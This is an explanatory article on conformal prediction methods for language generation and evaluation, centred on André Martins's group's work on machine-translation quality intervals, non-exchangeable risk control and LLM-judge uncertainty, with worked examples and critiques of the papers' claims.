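# André Martins's conformal prediction methods for language generation and evaluation

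## What conformal prediction guarantees and what it assumes about the data

Conformal prediction is a statistical procedure that turns a model's single answer into a set of answers, or an interval if the answer is a number, and guarantees how often such sets contain the correct answer. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026, *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*). Language model researchers took it up much later. André Martins, a professor at Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, leads SARDINE, a natural language processing research group at Técnico and Instituto de Telecomunicações. Since 2023, Martins and various co-authors have applied conformal prediction to language, first to programs that score translations and then to programs that write text.

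*Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, a 2024 survey by Campos, Farinhas and colleagues with Martins as senior author, explains their reasons most clearly. Many language systems now generate several candidate outputs and then rerank them or take a vote. This improves quality and reduces hallucinations (fluent output with no basis in fact). But reranking does not measure how uncertain the chosen output is, and it carries no formal guarantee. In medicine or education a guarantee may be necessary, and a system that has one can abstain or defer to a person when it is too unsure. Campos and colleagues describe a robot planner from 2023 that works roughly this way. A language model rates the possible next actions, and conformal prediction selects a set of them. The robot goes ahead only if the set contains exactly one action, and otherwise asks for help.

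### From a model's scores to a prediction set

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, divides the labelled data into a training set and a calibration set, which is kept out of training. The survey illustrates the procedure with a classifier that predicts a disease from a clinical report.

The classifier is already trained and gives each possible disease a probability. The calibration set consists of n further reports whose correct disease is known; about 1,000 is a reasonable size for most purposes. The method also needs a non-conformity score, which measures how badly a candidate answer fits an input according to the model. For a classifier, a common choice is one minus the candidate's probability, so a disease with probability 0.95 scores 0.05 and one with probability 0.10 scores 0.90.

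Calibration means computing the score of the correct disease for each of the n reports and sorting these scores from lowest to highest. The user chooses an error rate, alpha, the share of misses to accept. The threshold, q-hat, is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − alpha), rounded up, in the sorted list. For each new report, the procedure scores every candidate disease, and those that score no higher than q-hat form the prediction set. The threshold needs computing only once, and the model needs no retraining.

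For numerical answers, the score can be the absolute difference between the model's prediction and the true value. The numbers that score at most q-hat then form an interval from the prediction minus q-hat to the prediction plus q-hat, with the same width for every input.

For example, with 19 calibration reports and alpha = 0.1, the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the threshold is 0.80, the prediction set for a new report contains every diagnosis that scores 0.80 or less, where the score is one minus the model's probability. If the model gives the report a 60% probability of pneumonia, 25% of bronchitis and 10% of asthma, the scores are 0.40, 0.75 and 0.90, so the set contains pneumonia and bronchitis.

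The score of the new report's correct disease and the 19 calibration scores make 20 numbers. If the new report is the same kind of case as the others, and no two scores are equal, its correct disease's score is equally likely to hold any of the 20 places in the ranking. The set contains the correct disease exactly when that score is among the 18 smallest, so coverage, the probability that the set contains the correct disease, is 18/20, or 90%, regardless of the model's accuracy.

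The "+ 1" in the formula counts the new case, and it matters most when calibration data are scarce. With 20 calibration scores, the ordinary 90% quantile would be the 18th smallest, and coverage would be 18/21, about 86%. The corrected formula selects the 19th, which gives 19/21, a little over 90%. With eight scores or fewer, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of scores, so the prediction set must contain every possible answer to guarantee 90% coverage.

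For any n, coverage without ties equals the rounded-up position divided by n + 1, as Tibshirani (2022) shows in the lecture slides *Advances and Challenges in Conformal Prediction*. Rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1), which yields the standard pair of bounds:

1 − alpha ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − alpha + 1/(n + 1)

With 1,000 calibration examples and alpha = 0.1, coverage therefore lies between 90% and about 90.1%. The lower bound holds even if scores tie, but the upper bound requires that there be no ties or that they be broken at random, a condition Campos and colleagues omit from the theorem. If every candidate had the same score, for instance, the threshold would equal that score, every candidate would enter the set, and coverage would be 100%.

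These probabilities are averages over both the draw of the calibration set and the new case. Someone who calibrates once uses the threshold from a single draw, so their coverage can differ from the average. If the scores are independent draws without ties, the standard deviation of that coverage is about 6.5 percentage points with 19 scores and about one point with 1,000, which is a good practical reason to use the larger number.

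The method sets labelled data aside because reusing the training data would break the ranking argument. Training pulls the model towards the answers in those data, so their scores tend to be lower than the score of a fresh case. The threshold is then too low and, as Tibshirani notes, the resulting intervals generally cover less than they should. An older variant, full conformal prediction, avoids the split by retraining the model for every candidate answer to every new input, which takes far too much computation for a large language model.

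### Exchangeability

All 20 places are equally likely if the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged. The coverage guarantee needs no other assumption about the data. The distribution can have any shape, and the guarantee holds even when the model fits the data very badly, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) stress in their textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*.

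Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, because their joint probability is a product, which is the same in any order. But exchangeable draws need not be independent. If two balls are drawn without replacement from an urn with three red balls and two blue ones, red then blue has probability 3/5 × 2/4 = 0.3, and blue then red has probability 2/5 × 3/4 = 0.3. The draws are exchangeable because the order makes no difference, yet the colour of the first ball changes the odds for the second. Exchangeable data can depend on one another in this symmetrical way, but they must all follow the same distribution. In this example, each ball, considered alone, is red with probability 3/5.

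Ordinary use can easily violate this assumption. Suppose a hospital calibrates its classifier on reports from a general ward and then runs it in a specialist clinic whose cases are harder. The scores of the correct diseases will tend to be higher than those in the calibration set, so a new score will land in place 19 or 20 more than one time in ten, and coverage will drop below 90%. The sets will look the same as before. One response, which Martins and co-authors took up from late 2023, is to give more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new case.

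### Why coverage is not enough

A procedure can satisfy the lower bound and still be useless, since a set that lists every disease always contains the right one. Even a procedure that returns all possible answers 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise has exactly 90% coverage for any input. Set size therefore matters as much as coverage, and researchers usually report the average set size or interval width alongside the coverage rate. Ideally, the sets are small for easy inputs and larger for hard ones.

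The quality of the model affects the length of the intervals. Tibshirani presents 2018 experiments by Lei and colleagues, with 200 examples and 2,000 features each, in which five regression methods, from the lasso to random forests, supplied the predictions. Coverage was almost exactly at the 90% target for all five, however the researchers tuned them. Interval length varied and largely followed the method's prediction error. A worse model's intervals include values that rarely occur, which makes them longer without reducing coverage.

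The choice of score has a similar effect. Angelopoulos and colleagues call it the most important decision in applying the procedure, since a poor score can produce sets too large to be informative. Tibshirani and colleagues prove that, among all methods with valid coverage for exchangeable data, the smallest sets on average come from a conformal method whose score is one divided by the true probability of the answer given the input. The simple classifier score, one minus the model's probability, would give the same sets if the model's probabilities were correct, because it would rank candidates in the same order and only the order determines which candidates enter the set. The model's probabilities are seldom correct, and their errors make the sets larger.

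On language tasks with few possible answers, prediction sets can be small enough to be useful. Campos and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment on labelling words by part of speech, in which fewer than 4% of the sets contained more than one label at a 99% coverage target.

The guarantee is also only marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all inputs, not for each kind of input. If 80% of reports are routine and the prediction sets cover 95% of those, the sets can cover as little as 70% of the remaining, difficult reports and still reach 90% overall. Conditional coverage would require 90% coverage within each group or, in its strictest form, for every input.

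No method can usefully achieve the strict version without further assumptions. Tibshirani and colleagues show that when the same input has no chance of occurring twice, a method that guarantees coverage at every input, for every possible distribution, produces sets at least as large on average as those of the all-or-nothing procedure above. If the answer can be any real number, the expected length of the interval is infinite. Long texts rarely repeat word for word, so the result is relevant to language, even though the set of possible texts is countable and some text must therefore have a chance of repeating. Coverage within a few groups chosen in advance is a more modest goal, and setting a separate threshold for each group achieves it.

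Marginal coverage alone does not bound the error rate among the questions that a system chooses to answer. Suppose a system answers only when its prediction set has a single member, which happens for 20% of inputs. At 90% marginal coverage, the sets miss the correct answer for 10% of all inputs, and all of these misses could fall among the single-member sets. Half of the system's answers would then be wrong, even though the guarantee still holds. Abstaining based on set size may work much better than this in practice.

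### Two obstacles in generated text

So far the examples have involved a short list of labels or a single number. For generated text, Campos and colleagues identify two obstacles.

One difficulty in applying conformal prediction to language generation is the number of possible outputs. The procedure builds its set by scoring every candidate, which is easy when the candidates are a list of diseases. But a language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 sequences of 20 tokens, too many for any computer to score. Most work on generation therefore samples a limited number of outputs and treats the problem as a multiple-choice question. This makes the calculation possible, but the set can no longer include a correct answer that the model never sampled, whatever the threshold. The survey lists as open questions how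 best to draw the samples and how considering only finitely many of them affects the results.

The other obstacle is that successive tokens are not exchangeable, because a language model chooses each one based on those before it. For example, a model gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" different probabilities, though they contain the same words. The next token's score is therefore no longer equally likely to hold any place among the calibration scores, and the calculation that gave 18 out of 20 is no longer valid. Whole texts, each with its own prompt, might still pass as exchangeable draws, but using them brings back the 10^94 candidates, which working one token at a time would reduce to the entries in the vocabulary.

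## 2023: Confidence intervals for machine translation quality scores

Scoring a translation avoids both obstacles because a score is a single number, not a sequence of tokens. Martins started with this problem, working with Chrysoula Zerva, also of Técnico. Their preprint, *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation* (Zerva and Martins, June 2023), used conformal prediction to put intervals around the scores that automatic metrics give to translations. The journal version (Zerva and Martins, 2024) adds metrics and changes one of the methods.

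COMET, the main metric in both versions, is a neural network that reads a source sentence, a machine translation and a human reference translation. It predicts the score a human annotator would give the machine translation. Annotators give these scores by direct assessment, rating each translation on a quality scale. Standardising each annotator's scores sets that person's average to 0 and standard deviation to 1, so a score of −1.5 is very poor.

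COMET scores come without an estimate of how far off they may be. *Early-Exit and Instant Confidence Translation Quality Estimation* (2025) explains that commercial translation pipelines may mark high-scoring translations as needing very little human attention, but that it is safer to have a person check a translation if its high score is very uncertain.

### From an uncertainty estimate to an interval

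To get wider intervals for translations that are harder to score, Zerva and Martins scale each interval by delta, an estimate of the metric's uncertainty about that particular translation. They compare six ways to obtain it:

- Monte Carlo dropout runs one model 100 times, switching off a different random part of the network each time, and measures how much the predictions vary.
- Deep ensembles train five copies of the model from different random starting points and measure how much the copies disagree.
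- Heteroscedastic regression trains the model to output a variance along with each score.
- Direct uncertainty prediction trains a second model, on held-out data, to predict the size of the first model's error.
- Quantile regression trains the model to predict the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the human score.
- The back-translation score is the difference between the metric's output for a source and its translation and its output when the two swap places. It involves no actual back-translation, and the journal version tests it only with COMET-QE, a variant of COMET that needs no reference.

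The first four methods produce a standard deviation, and delta is 1.64 times that standard deviation. If the errors were normally distributed with that standard deviation, the prediction plus or minus delta would cover 90% of human scores. For quantile regression, delta is the distance from the median to the outer percentile on each side, so it can differ above and below the median.

Writing y for the human score and ŷ for the metric's prediction, the non-conformity score and the resulting interval are:

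score = |y − ŷ| / delta

interval = from ŷ − q-hat × delta to ŷ + q-hat × delta

Suppose COMET predicts 0.30 for a calibration translation, delta is 0.90 and the human score is −0.60. The error is 0.90, so the non-conformity score, which is the error divided by delta, is 1.00. Suppose also that the threshold over all calibration translations is 1.28, the value Zerva and Martins found for heteroscedastic regression. A new translation with the same prediction and delta then gets an interval of 0.30 ± 1.15 (1.28 × 0.90), or −0.85 to 1.45. With a delta of 0.40, the interval would be −0.21 to 0.81.

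Conformal prediction multiplies each translation's uncertainty estimate, delta, by the same threshold. This corrects the overall size of the intervals, but the uncertainty estimates alone determine which translations get wider ones.

### Coverage and width at a 90% target

Zerva and Martins trained the metrics on human scores from the 2017 to 2019 editions of WMT, an annual machine translation conference. They took the calibration and test data from the 2020 edition, which has nine language pairs into English and seven out of it. They drew the calibration set at random, with each language pair equally represented, and averaged the results over repeated draws.

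They also tried an ordinary calibration method, which adjusts the uncertainty estimates linearly to minimise the average gap between stated and actual coverage across many confidence levels. The table gives the results for COMET. The coverage figures and thresholds come from the journal version, and the widths come from the preprint, whose thresholds differ slightly.

| Uncertainty estimate | Coverage as it stands | After ordinary calibration | After conformal prediction | Threshold | Average width after conformal prediction |
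|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 23.8% | 66.6% | 90.0% | 8.08 | 2.63 |
| Deep ensembles | 29.1% | 66.2% | 91.3% | 6.99 | 3.07 |
| Heteroscedastic regression | 82.0% | 68.3% | 89.9% | 1.28 | 2.30 |
| Direct uncertainty prediction | 86.0% | 66.1% | 89.9% | 1.11 | 2.49 |
| Quantile regression | 77.8% | not reported | 90.2% | 1.29 | 2.41 |

The two methods that measure disagreement between predictions produced intervals that were far too narrow, since predictions can agree closely and still all be wrong. Heteroscedastic regression and direct uncertainty prediction came much closer to the target coverage, probably because their training ties the uncertainty estimate to the metric's actual errors.

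Ordinary calibration helped the two worst methods but made the two best ones worse. It makes one adjustment for all confidence levels, which may not be right at 90%. Conformal prediction's task is easier because it targets a single level, but an adjustment that gives 66% coverage is of little use to someone who wants 90%.

Conformal prediction raised coverage by widening the intervals. They grew from about 0.33 to 2.63 for dropout and from about 2.2 to 2.49 for direct uncertainty prediction, where the starting widths are estimated by dividing the preprint's final widths by its thresholds. The final intervals are wide. If standardised scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an interval of width 3.3 would cover 90% of them without using any information about the translation. By this rough comparison, the metric and its uncertainty estimate together narrow the interval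 by at most 30%, and by only 7% with deep ensembles.

### Does a low threshold identify a good uncertainty estimate?

In the journal version, Zerva and Martins suggest that the threshold can also guide the choice of uncertainty estimate. A good estimate should be high where the metric's error is large, so they compute the correlation between estimates and errors on the test data. Methods with lower thresholds tended to have higher correlations. With COMET, for instance, dropout had a threshold of 8.08 and a correlation of 0.04, while direct uncertainty prediction had 1.11 and 0.27.

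A lower threshold did not always come with a higher correlation. With COMET, quantile regression had the highest correlation, 0.34, but not the lowest threshold. With UniTE, which also reads the source, translation and reference, heteroscedastic regression had the lowest threshold, 1.36, but a correlation of only 0.17, against 0.35 for quantile regression at 1.56. The exception is even larger with BLEURT, which ignores the source sentence. Dropout had a threshold of 38.72 and a correlation of 0.29, better than deep ensembles (13.92 and 0.18) and slightly better than heteroscedastic regression (1.31 and 0.28). The method with the lowest threshold had the highest correlation, or tied for it, with only two of the four metrics.

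Another reason for doubt is that the threshold depends on the scale of the deltas. If every delta is ten times larger, every non-conformity score is ten times smaller, and so is the threshold. The product of threshold and delta stays the same, and so do the intervals and the correlation. Multiplying dropout's deltas for COMET by 8.08 would lower its threshold to 1, below that of every other method in the table, without improving the intervals.

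A low threshold mainly shows that delta was already about the right size, which conformal prediction would have corrected anyway. Average width after conformal prediction is a better measure because rescaling delta does not change it. Deep ensembles had a lower threshold than dropout, but their intervals were wider on average.

### Uneven coverage and separate thresholds

The 90% coverage is only marginal, meaning that it holds on average, and coverage varied widely between language pairs. With dropout, it was 95% to 98% for the seven pairs out of English but only 81% to 89% for the nine pairs into English. Across the five uncertainty estimates, coverage was below 90% in 38 of the 45 results for translation into English, compared with 7 of the 35 for translation out of English. The lowest coverage was 78.6%, for Pashto into English with direct uncertainty prediction.

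In Zerva and Martins's figures, the exception to this pattern is heteroscedastic regression, which fell below 90% for six of the seven language pairs out of English. They write, however, that the exception is direct uncertainty prediction.

To fix this, they used equalized conformal prediction, which computes a separate threshold for each language pair so that the guarantee holds within each pair. All 80 results then fell between 87.7% and 91.7%.

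For a numerical attribute such as sentence length, Mondrian conformal prediction sorts the calibration examples, divides them into bins, and sets a separate threshold for each bin. Thresholds are less reliable for smaller bins. With 100 calibration examples in a bin, the minimum in the journal version, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration draws is about three percentage points. Zerva and Martins found that where coverage was already even, separate thresholds brought no significant benefit and sometimes lowered coverage slightly.

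Translation quality is the most important attribute and the hardest to handle. In the preprint, Zerva and Martins report that coverage dropped below 50% for translations with human scores of −1.5 or lower, but in the journal version they give the same figure for translations with predicted scores of −1.5 or lower.

The preprint and the journal version also correct uneven coverage differently. The preprint forms the bins from human scores. Because a new translation's human score is unknown, the procedure assigns it to the bin whose average is closest to the metric's prediction. This raised coverage for the worst translations but left it far from 90%. The journal version forms the bins from predicted scores, which are available for both calibration and test translations, and this made coverage even.

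The later procedure is valid, but it solves an easier problem. It gives 90% coverage among translations with low predicted scores, which are not always the ones that people rate low. Suppose a fluent mistranslation has a human score of −2.0 and COMET predicts 0.30. The procedure puts it in a bin with average translations and uses their threshold. The human score lies far outside the interval from the earlier example, −0.85 to 1.45. Translations with very low human scores include many such overestimates, so coverage among them can stay low even when every bin of predicted scores reaches 90%. These misses matter most to someone deciding which translations need a human editor.

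### Random splits and real shifts

The calibration and test translations were random parts of one dataset, so they were exchangeable. The theorem therefore predicts coverage near 90% for any uncertainty estimate, good or bad. The result confirms that the procedure was implemented correctly, but it is little evidence that coverage would hold for a company that calibrates on last year's news articles and then scores this year's legal contracts.

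The method in *Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions* (Giovannotti, 2023) divides the signed error by a measure of distance to the nearest neighbours in the training data. It produces a full probability distribution for the quality score, so a user can find the probability that a translation falls below some minimum. The method was compared with a baseline that used a normal distribution with the same variance for every translation.

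The data covered six language pairs from WMT 2020. In the main experiment, Giovannotti shuffled the data before dividing it into training, validation and test sets. An appendix reports the same experiment with the original division, in which, for example, the training and test scores for Estonian into English visibly follow different distributions.

Calibration error, the average gap between the intended and actual error rates over 50 confidence levels, was higher without shuffling for all six pairs, and its average doubled from 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points. The conformal method beat the baseline on every pair with shuffled data but on only three of six with the original division. Broken exchangeability doesn't explain all of this, because the test sets also changed. The baseline's error for English into German, for example, fell from 13.9 to 6.6 points. Both parts of the data still came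 from the same year's dataset, so a change of subject or translation system could increase the conformal method's error further.

Giovannotti's intervals were also wide. For Estonian into English, the average 90% interval covered about 55 points on the original scale of 0 to 100. An interval that wide could run from 40, which the annotation guidelines describe as a translation with major mistakes, to 95, a perfect one. The conformal method was no better than the baseline at identifying the worst tenth of translations.

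### Intervals for language-model judges

Many developers now ask a large language model to rate a text, often on a scale from 1 to 5, and researchers have also begun to compute conformal intervals for these ratings. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested nine conformal methods with three judge models. The methods used the scores that the judge assigned internally to each possible rating to predict an interval for the human rating.

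On SummEval, a set of 1,600 rated summaries of news articles, the method Sheng and colleagues recommend for its balance of coverage and interval width covered 89% to 91% of human ratings. On four sets of reasoning problems, it covered only 84% to 88%, and another method's coverage fell as low as 69%. They suggest that the small datasets, about 200 examples each, led to poor calibration. But a small calibration set does not lower average coverage, and these figures are averages over 30 random splits. Another possible cause is that several methods must fit a model before they calibrate, while the paper mentions only a calibration half and a test half. Using the same examples for fitting and calibration would make the threshold too low.

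Prediction sets with valid coverage can also be so large that they are nearly useless. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested four judges on part of SummEval, and coverage exceeded 90% for every judge and criterion. However, the average set contained 4.5 to 5.0 of the five possible ratings for fluency and factual consistency, and about three for relevance. The judges, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, are well behind current models, so a stronger judge might do better.

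Gupta and Kumar propose using set size to decide which texts need a human rating. This is doubtful because their score is the plain difference between the judge's rating and the human one, with no delta, so set size depends only on the judge's rating for a given judge and criterion. With a threshold of 1, a rating of 5 always gives the set {4, 5} and a rating of 3 always gives {2, 3, 4}, regardless of the text's difficulty. The correlation between set size and error was 0.58 over all the data but only −0.01 to 0.34 within each criterion, so much of the overall correlation reflects differences between criteria.

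Different judges can rate the same text differently. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) combines their ratings by computing an interval for each judge and taking a weighted average of the endpoints. The averaged interval has no coverage guarantee, so Liu recalibrates it on a separate tenth of the data. This restores the guarantee, but only if new cases are exchangeable with that tenth.

Coverage can fall severely under a real shift in the data. Sheng and colleagues calibrated on the news summaries and tested on summaries of dialogues, then did the reverse. Only one of the 24 combinations of judge, criterion and direction reached 90% coverage before they rounded the intervals to possible ratings. For factual consistency in dialogue summaries, coverage was 18% to 24%. Rounding outwards helped, but coverage for consistency still reached only about 31%.

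*SCOPE* (2026) reports a similar failure for judges that pick the better of two answers and abstain when unsure. A threshold meant to limit errors to 10% allowed up to 20% when the calibration benchmark was easier than the test benchmark. When the calibration benchmark was harder, the threshold was too cautious, with error rates of 3.5% to 6.7%. The limit held when the two benchmarks were similarly difficult.

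Training a model on a judge's ratings also causes distribution shift, because each update changes the answers the judge rates. *Range-GRPO* (2026), a training method that uses intervals as rewards, compensates by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the model's current answers.

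## Late 2023: Guarantees when the data are not exchangeable

When the data shift, weighting calibration examples by their similarity to the new case preserves some of the coverage guarantee. Barber, Candès and colleagues calculated how much in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2022). In late 2023, Martins and co-authors extended the result from coverage to other measures of error.

### Weighted calibration and the coverage gap

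The user must give each calibration example a weight between 0 and 1 before looking at the data. The new case has weight 1. The method normalizes the weights by dividing each by their total, including the new case's 1. It then sorts the calibration scores from lowest to highest and adds up their normalized weights until the sum reaches 1 − alpha. The score at that point is the threshold, q-hat. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary threshold.

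Suppose the hospital that moves its classifier to a specialist clinic has 60 calibration reports from the clinic and 400 from the general ward. It gives each clinic report a weight of 1 and each ward report a weight of 0.1, so the total weight is 60 + 40 + 1 = 101. The ward reports make up 87% of the calibration set but carry only 40% of the weight.

Barber and colleagues prove that, for any data whatsoever:

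coverage ≥ 1 − alpha − (sum over calibration examples of normalized weight × distance)

The distance for each example measures how much the distribution of the whole data sequence, made up of the calibration examples followed by the new case, changes when that example and the new case swap places. This total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event before and after the swap. It is 0 if the swap does not change the distribution and 1 if the original and swapped sequences can always be told apart. The weighted sum of these distances is the coverage gap, the amount by which guaranteed coverage can fall below the target.

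If the normalized weights of the calibration examples sum to 0.99 and every distance is 0.1, the gap is 0.099, so guaranteed coverage is only about 80% for a 90% target. In the hospital example, suppose the distance is 0 for clinic reports and 0.3 for ward reports. The gap is then 0.12 and guaranteed coverage is 78%, compared with 64% if the weights were equal.

If the data are exchangeable, every distance is zero and any fixed weights preserve the full 90% coverage. Low weights make the threshold depend on fewer examples, so it is less stable and the sets are often larger. Setting every calibration example's weight to zero would eliminate the gap, but the prediction set would then have to include every possible answer.

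For data that arrive over time, Barber and colleagues suggest weights that shrink with age, such as 0.99 for the latest example and 0.99² for the one before. If the examples are independent and the distribution changed abruptly k steps ago, the coverage gap is at most 0.99^k, which is 37 percentage points after 100 steps and 10 points after 230. The bound is of little use soon after a large change, but it is much better for slow drift. If the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 per step in total variation distance, the gap is at most two points.

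Actual coverage can be much better than the bound. On records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, the standard method covered 85.2% of values at a 90% target, and the weighted method covered 89.0% with intervals about 7% wider.

### Why the bound compares whole sequences

*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* (Ulmer, Zerva and Martins, 2024) states the bound using a different distance, the one between the distribution of a single calibration example and that of the new case. This distance is easier to picture, but the resulting bound can overstate coverage.

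Barber and colleagues show that for independent data, a single-point distance of d allows a swap distance as large as 2d − d², so a single-point distance of 0.1 can mean a swap distance of 0.19. If the normalized weights sum to 0.99, the guaranteed coverage is then about 71%, while Ulmer and colleagues' formula gives 80%.

If the data are dependent, single-point distances may not reveal a loss of coverage. Suppose there are at least nine calibration scores, all copies of one random draw, and the new score is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. Every single-point distance is zero, so the formula would guarantee 90% coverage. The actual coverage is 50%, because the threshold equals the copied score and the new score is below it only half the time. The swap distance is 1 here, because a swap changes the position of the one score that differs from the rest, so the original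 bound gives no guarantee. This matters for language because the tokens in a text depend on one another.

The original bound also has a tighter form that compares only the sequences of scores. The gap may therefore be small even when two sets of texts differ completely in subject and wording, if they produce similar scores.

### From missed answers to other losses

Under a coverage guarantee, every miss counts as equally bad. But if a document has four correct topic labels, a set that contains three of them is better than one that contains none. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and others developed for exchangeable data, limits the average of a loss, such as the share of correct labels missing from the set. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) combines this method with the weights of Barber and colleagues. Martins is the senior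 author of the paper, which appeared as a preprint in October 2023 and at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024.

The loss must lie between two known limits, A and B, and must never rise as the set grows. A parameter, lambda, controls the size of the set, with larger values giving larger sets. Writing L_i for the loss on calibration example i and w_i for its weight before normalization, the procedure chooses the smallest lambda for which:

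(w_1 L_1 + … + w_n L_n + B) / (w_1 + … + w_n + 1) ≤ alpha

Here alpha is the average loss the user will accept, and B stands in for the unknown loss on the new case. The theorem then guarantees:

expected loss ≤ alpha + (B − A) × coverage gap

When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this bound is the same as Barber and colleagues' bound. If the loss is between 0 and 1, the target is 0.2 and the gap is 0.099, the expected loss is at most about 0.3.

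The proof begins with an ideal lambda, the smallest at which the weighted average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most alpha. Nobody can compute it because it depends on the new case's true loss. The actual procedure uses the worst possible loss for the new case instead, so its lambda is at least as large and its loss is no higher. This remains true if the new case swaps places with a calibration example, because no example has a higher weight than the new case.

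We pick one of the n + 1 cases at random, with probabilities equal to the normalized weights, and swap it with the new case. If swaps had no effect on the distribution, the expected loss on the new case would be at most the weighted average over all cases, which is at most alpha. If swaps do change the distribution, the expected value of a quantity between A and B can change by at most B − A times the total variation distance. Averaging this bound over the possible swaps gives the extra term in the theorem.

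### Choosing the weights

The theorem holds for any fixed weights but doesn't indicate which to use. Minimizing the gap alone would set every calibration weight to zero. Farinhas and colleagues therefore minimize the gap minus beta times the entropy of the normalized weights, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread. The solution makes each weight proportional to:

exp(−(B − A) × distance / beta)

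The paper prints this formula with multiplication by beta, but the minimization gives division by beta. A larger beta should make the weights more even, and multiplying by beta would make them less even.

If the distance grows in proportion to an example's age, the weights shrink by a constant factor with each step back in time, as Barber and colleagues had suggested. The entropy argument supports this pattern, but the user must still choose the factor because the rate of drift and beta are unknown. Farinhas and colleagues used 0.99 in their time series tests, the same value as Barber and colleagues.

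### Tests with changing data

The first test used synthetic data with 2,000 time steps and up to ten correct labels per example. At each step, the researchers trained a classifier on half of the earlier data and calibrated on the other half. The loss was the share of correct labels missing from the set, with a target of 0.2. The table gives the average loss over ten runs.

| Data | Standard risk control | Weighted risk control |
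|---|---|---|
| Exchangeable | 0.191 | 0.181 |
| Two abrupt changes | 0.246 | 0.196 |
| Gradual drift | 0.225 | 0.182 |

The standard method's loss exceeded the target in both settings where the data changed, while the weighted method's loss met it. Part of the difference arises because the weighted method is more cautious. Its calibration weights sum to only about 50, so its allowance for the new case's unknown loss stays at about 0.02, whereas the standard method's allowance shrinks as data accumulate. This probably explains why the weighted method's loss was 0.010 lower even on exchangeable data. But its loss was 0.050 lower with abrupt changes and 0.043 lower with drift, so most of the improvement came from favouring recent examples.

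These are also averages over time. After an abrupt change, the weighted method returned to the target sooner than the standard one, but its losses still rose at first.

A second test used the same electricity records as Barber and colleagues. The loss measured how far the true value fell outside the interval. The standard method's loss rose above the target during the noisier middle period, while the weighted method's stayed close to it. When the researchers shuffled the records, all the methods performed similarly.

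### The question-answering test

The only language experiment in the paper used Natural Questions, a dataset of factual questions. One model retrieved passages from Wikipedia, and another extracted candidate answers from them. Answers were scored with F1, which measures word overlap from 0 to 1. The loss was one minus the best F1 score between any answer in the prediction set and any correct answer, and the target was 0.3. Farinhas and colleagues gave more weight to calibration questions whose embeddings, numerical representations of their meaning, were closer to the new question's embedding.

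Both methods had an average loss of 0.30. The weighted method needed an average of 23.0 answers per set, 6.5% fewer than the standard method's 24.6.

This result suggests that a threshold adapted to each question can make the sets slightly smaller at the same average loss. It does not test robustness to a shift, because the splits were random, as in the translation experiments, and so the standard method already had a full guarantee. The researchers drew 2,500 questions for calibration and 1,110 for testing, and repeated this 1,000 times.

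The theorem does not apply directly either, because its proof requires the weights to stay the same when two cases swap places, and here they depend on the new question. If the new question is about football, other football questions get high weights, but if it swapped places with a chemistry question, other chemistry questions would get the high weights instead.

Farinhas and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a modified bound, following a suggestion by Barber and colleagues. It replaces each distance with the distance conditional on the weights and averages the result over the possible weights. They argue that the experiment shows this bound is useful in practice.

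The modified bound is probably too loose to be informative. Given the weights, the original and swapped sequences are easy to tell apart, because the weights match the questions' similarities to the new question only in the original. If the similarities all differ, the conditional distance is 1 even for exchangeable data, and the bound allows almost any loss. Comparing only the sequences of losses might give much smaller distances, but the paper does not estimate them. The observed loss of 0.30 shows that the procedure worked on this dataset, but it is weak evidence about the bound.

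The theorem still holds when the weights reflect similarity, as long as the user fixes them in advance. Farinhas and colleagues suggest weighting by user or subject area. Barber and colleagues weighted counties by the similarity of their 2016 demographics when they predicted county votes in the 2020 US presidential election.

### When none of the sampled answers is right

The question-answering test also required a good answer among the candidates. The researchers used several hundred candidates per question, which was enough to reach the target. If the average loss had stayed above 0.3 even with every candidate in the set, no lambda would have satisfied the rule. This is more likely when the candidates are a few answers sampled from a language model.

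Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, calculate the lowest error rate that a given number of samples allows. They sample 20 answers to each calibration question and count the questions for which none is right. Dividing this count by n + 1 gives the minimum. For example, if all 20 answers are wrong for 300 of 2,000 calibration questions, the minimum is about 15%. A target of 80% coverage is then feasible, but 90% is not. (Strictly, their calibration rule also counts the new question as a possible failure, which adds one to the 300.)

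Above the minimum, ordinary conformal risk control gives the usual guarantee, with a loss of 1 if the set contains no right answer. In tests on six datasets with five models, coverage generally met feasible targets and fell short of infeasible ones. Taking more samples lowered the minimum, with diminishing returns. The guarantee also depends on what counts as right. Li and colleagues accepted an answer if its automatic similarity score against the reference answer passed a cutoff, and changing the cutoff changed the minimum.

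Coverage can fall far below its target when a model's sampled answers often include no right one. In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) sampled 50 answers per question and aimed for 90% coverage. With Qwen3-8B, coverage was 81% on TriviaQA but only 37% on SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions. In 16 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, coverage equalled the share of questions with a right answer among the samples, so no other threshold could have raised it. That share rose only from 61% for Qwen3-8B to 66% for the larger Qwen3-32B. Both models are small by current standards, and a frontier model would probably do better.

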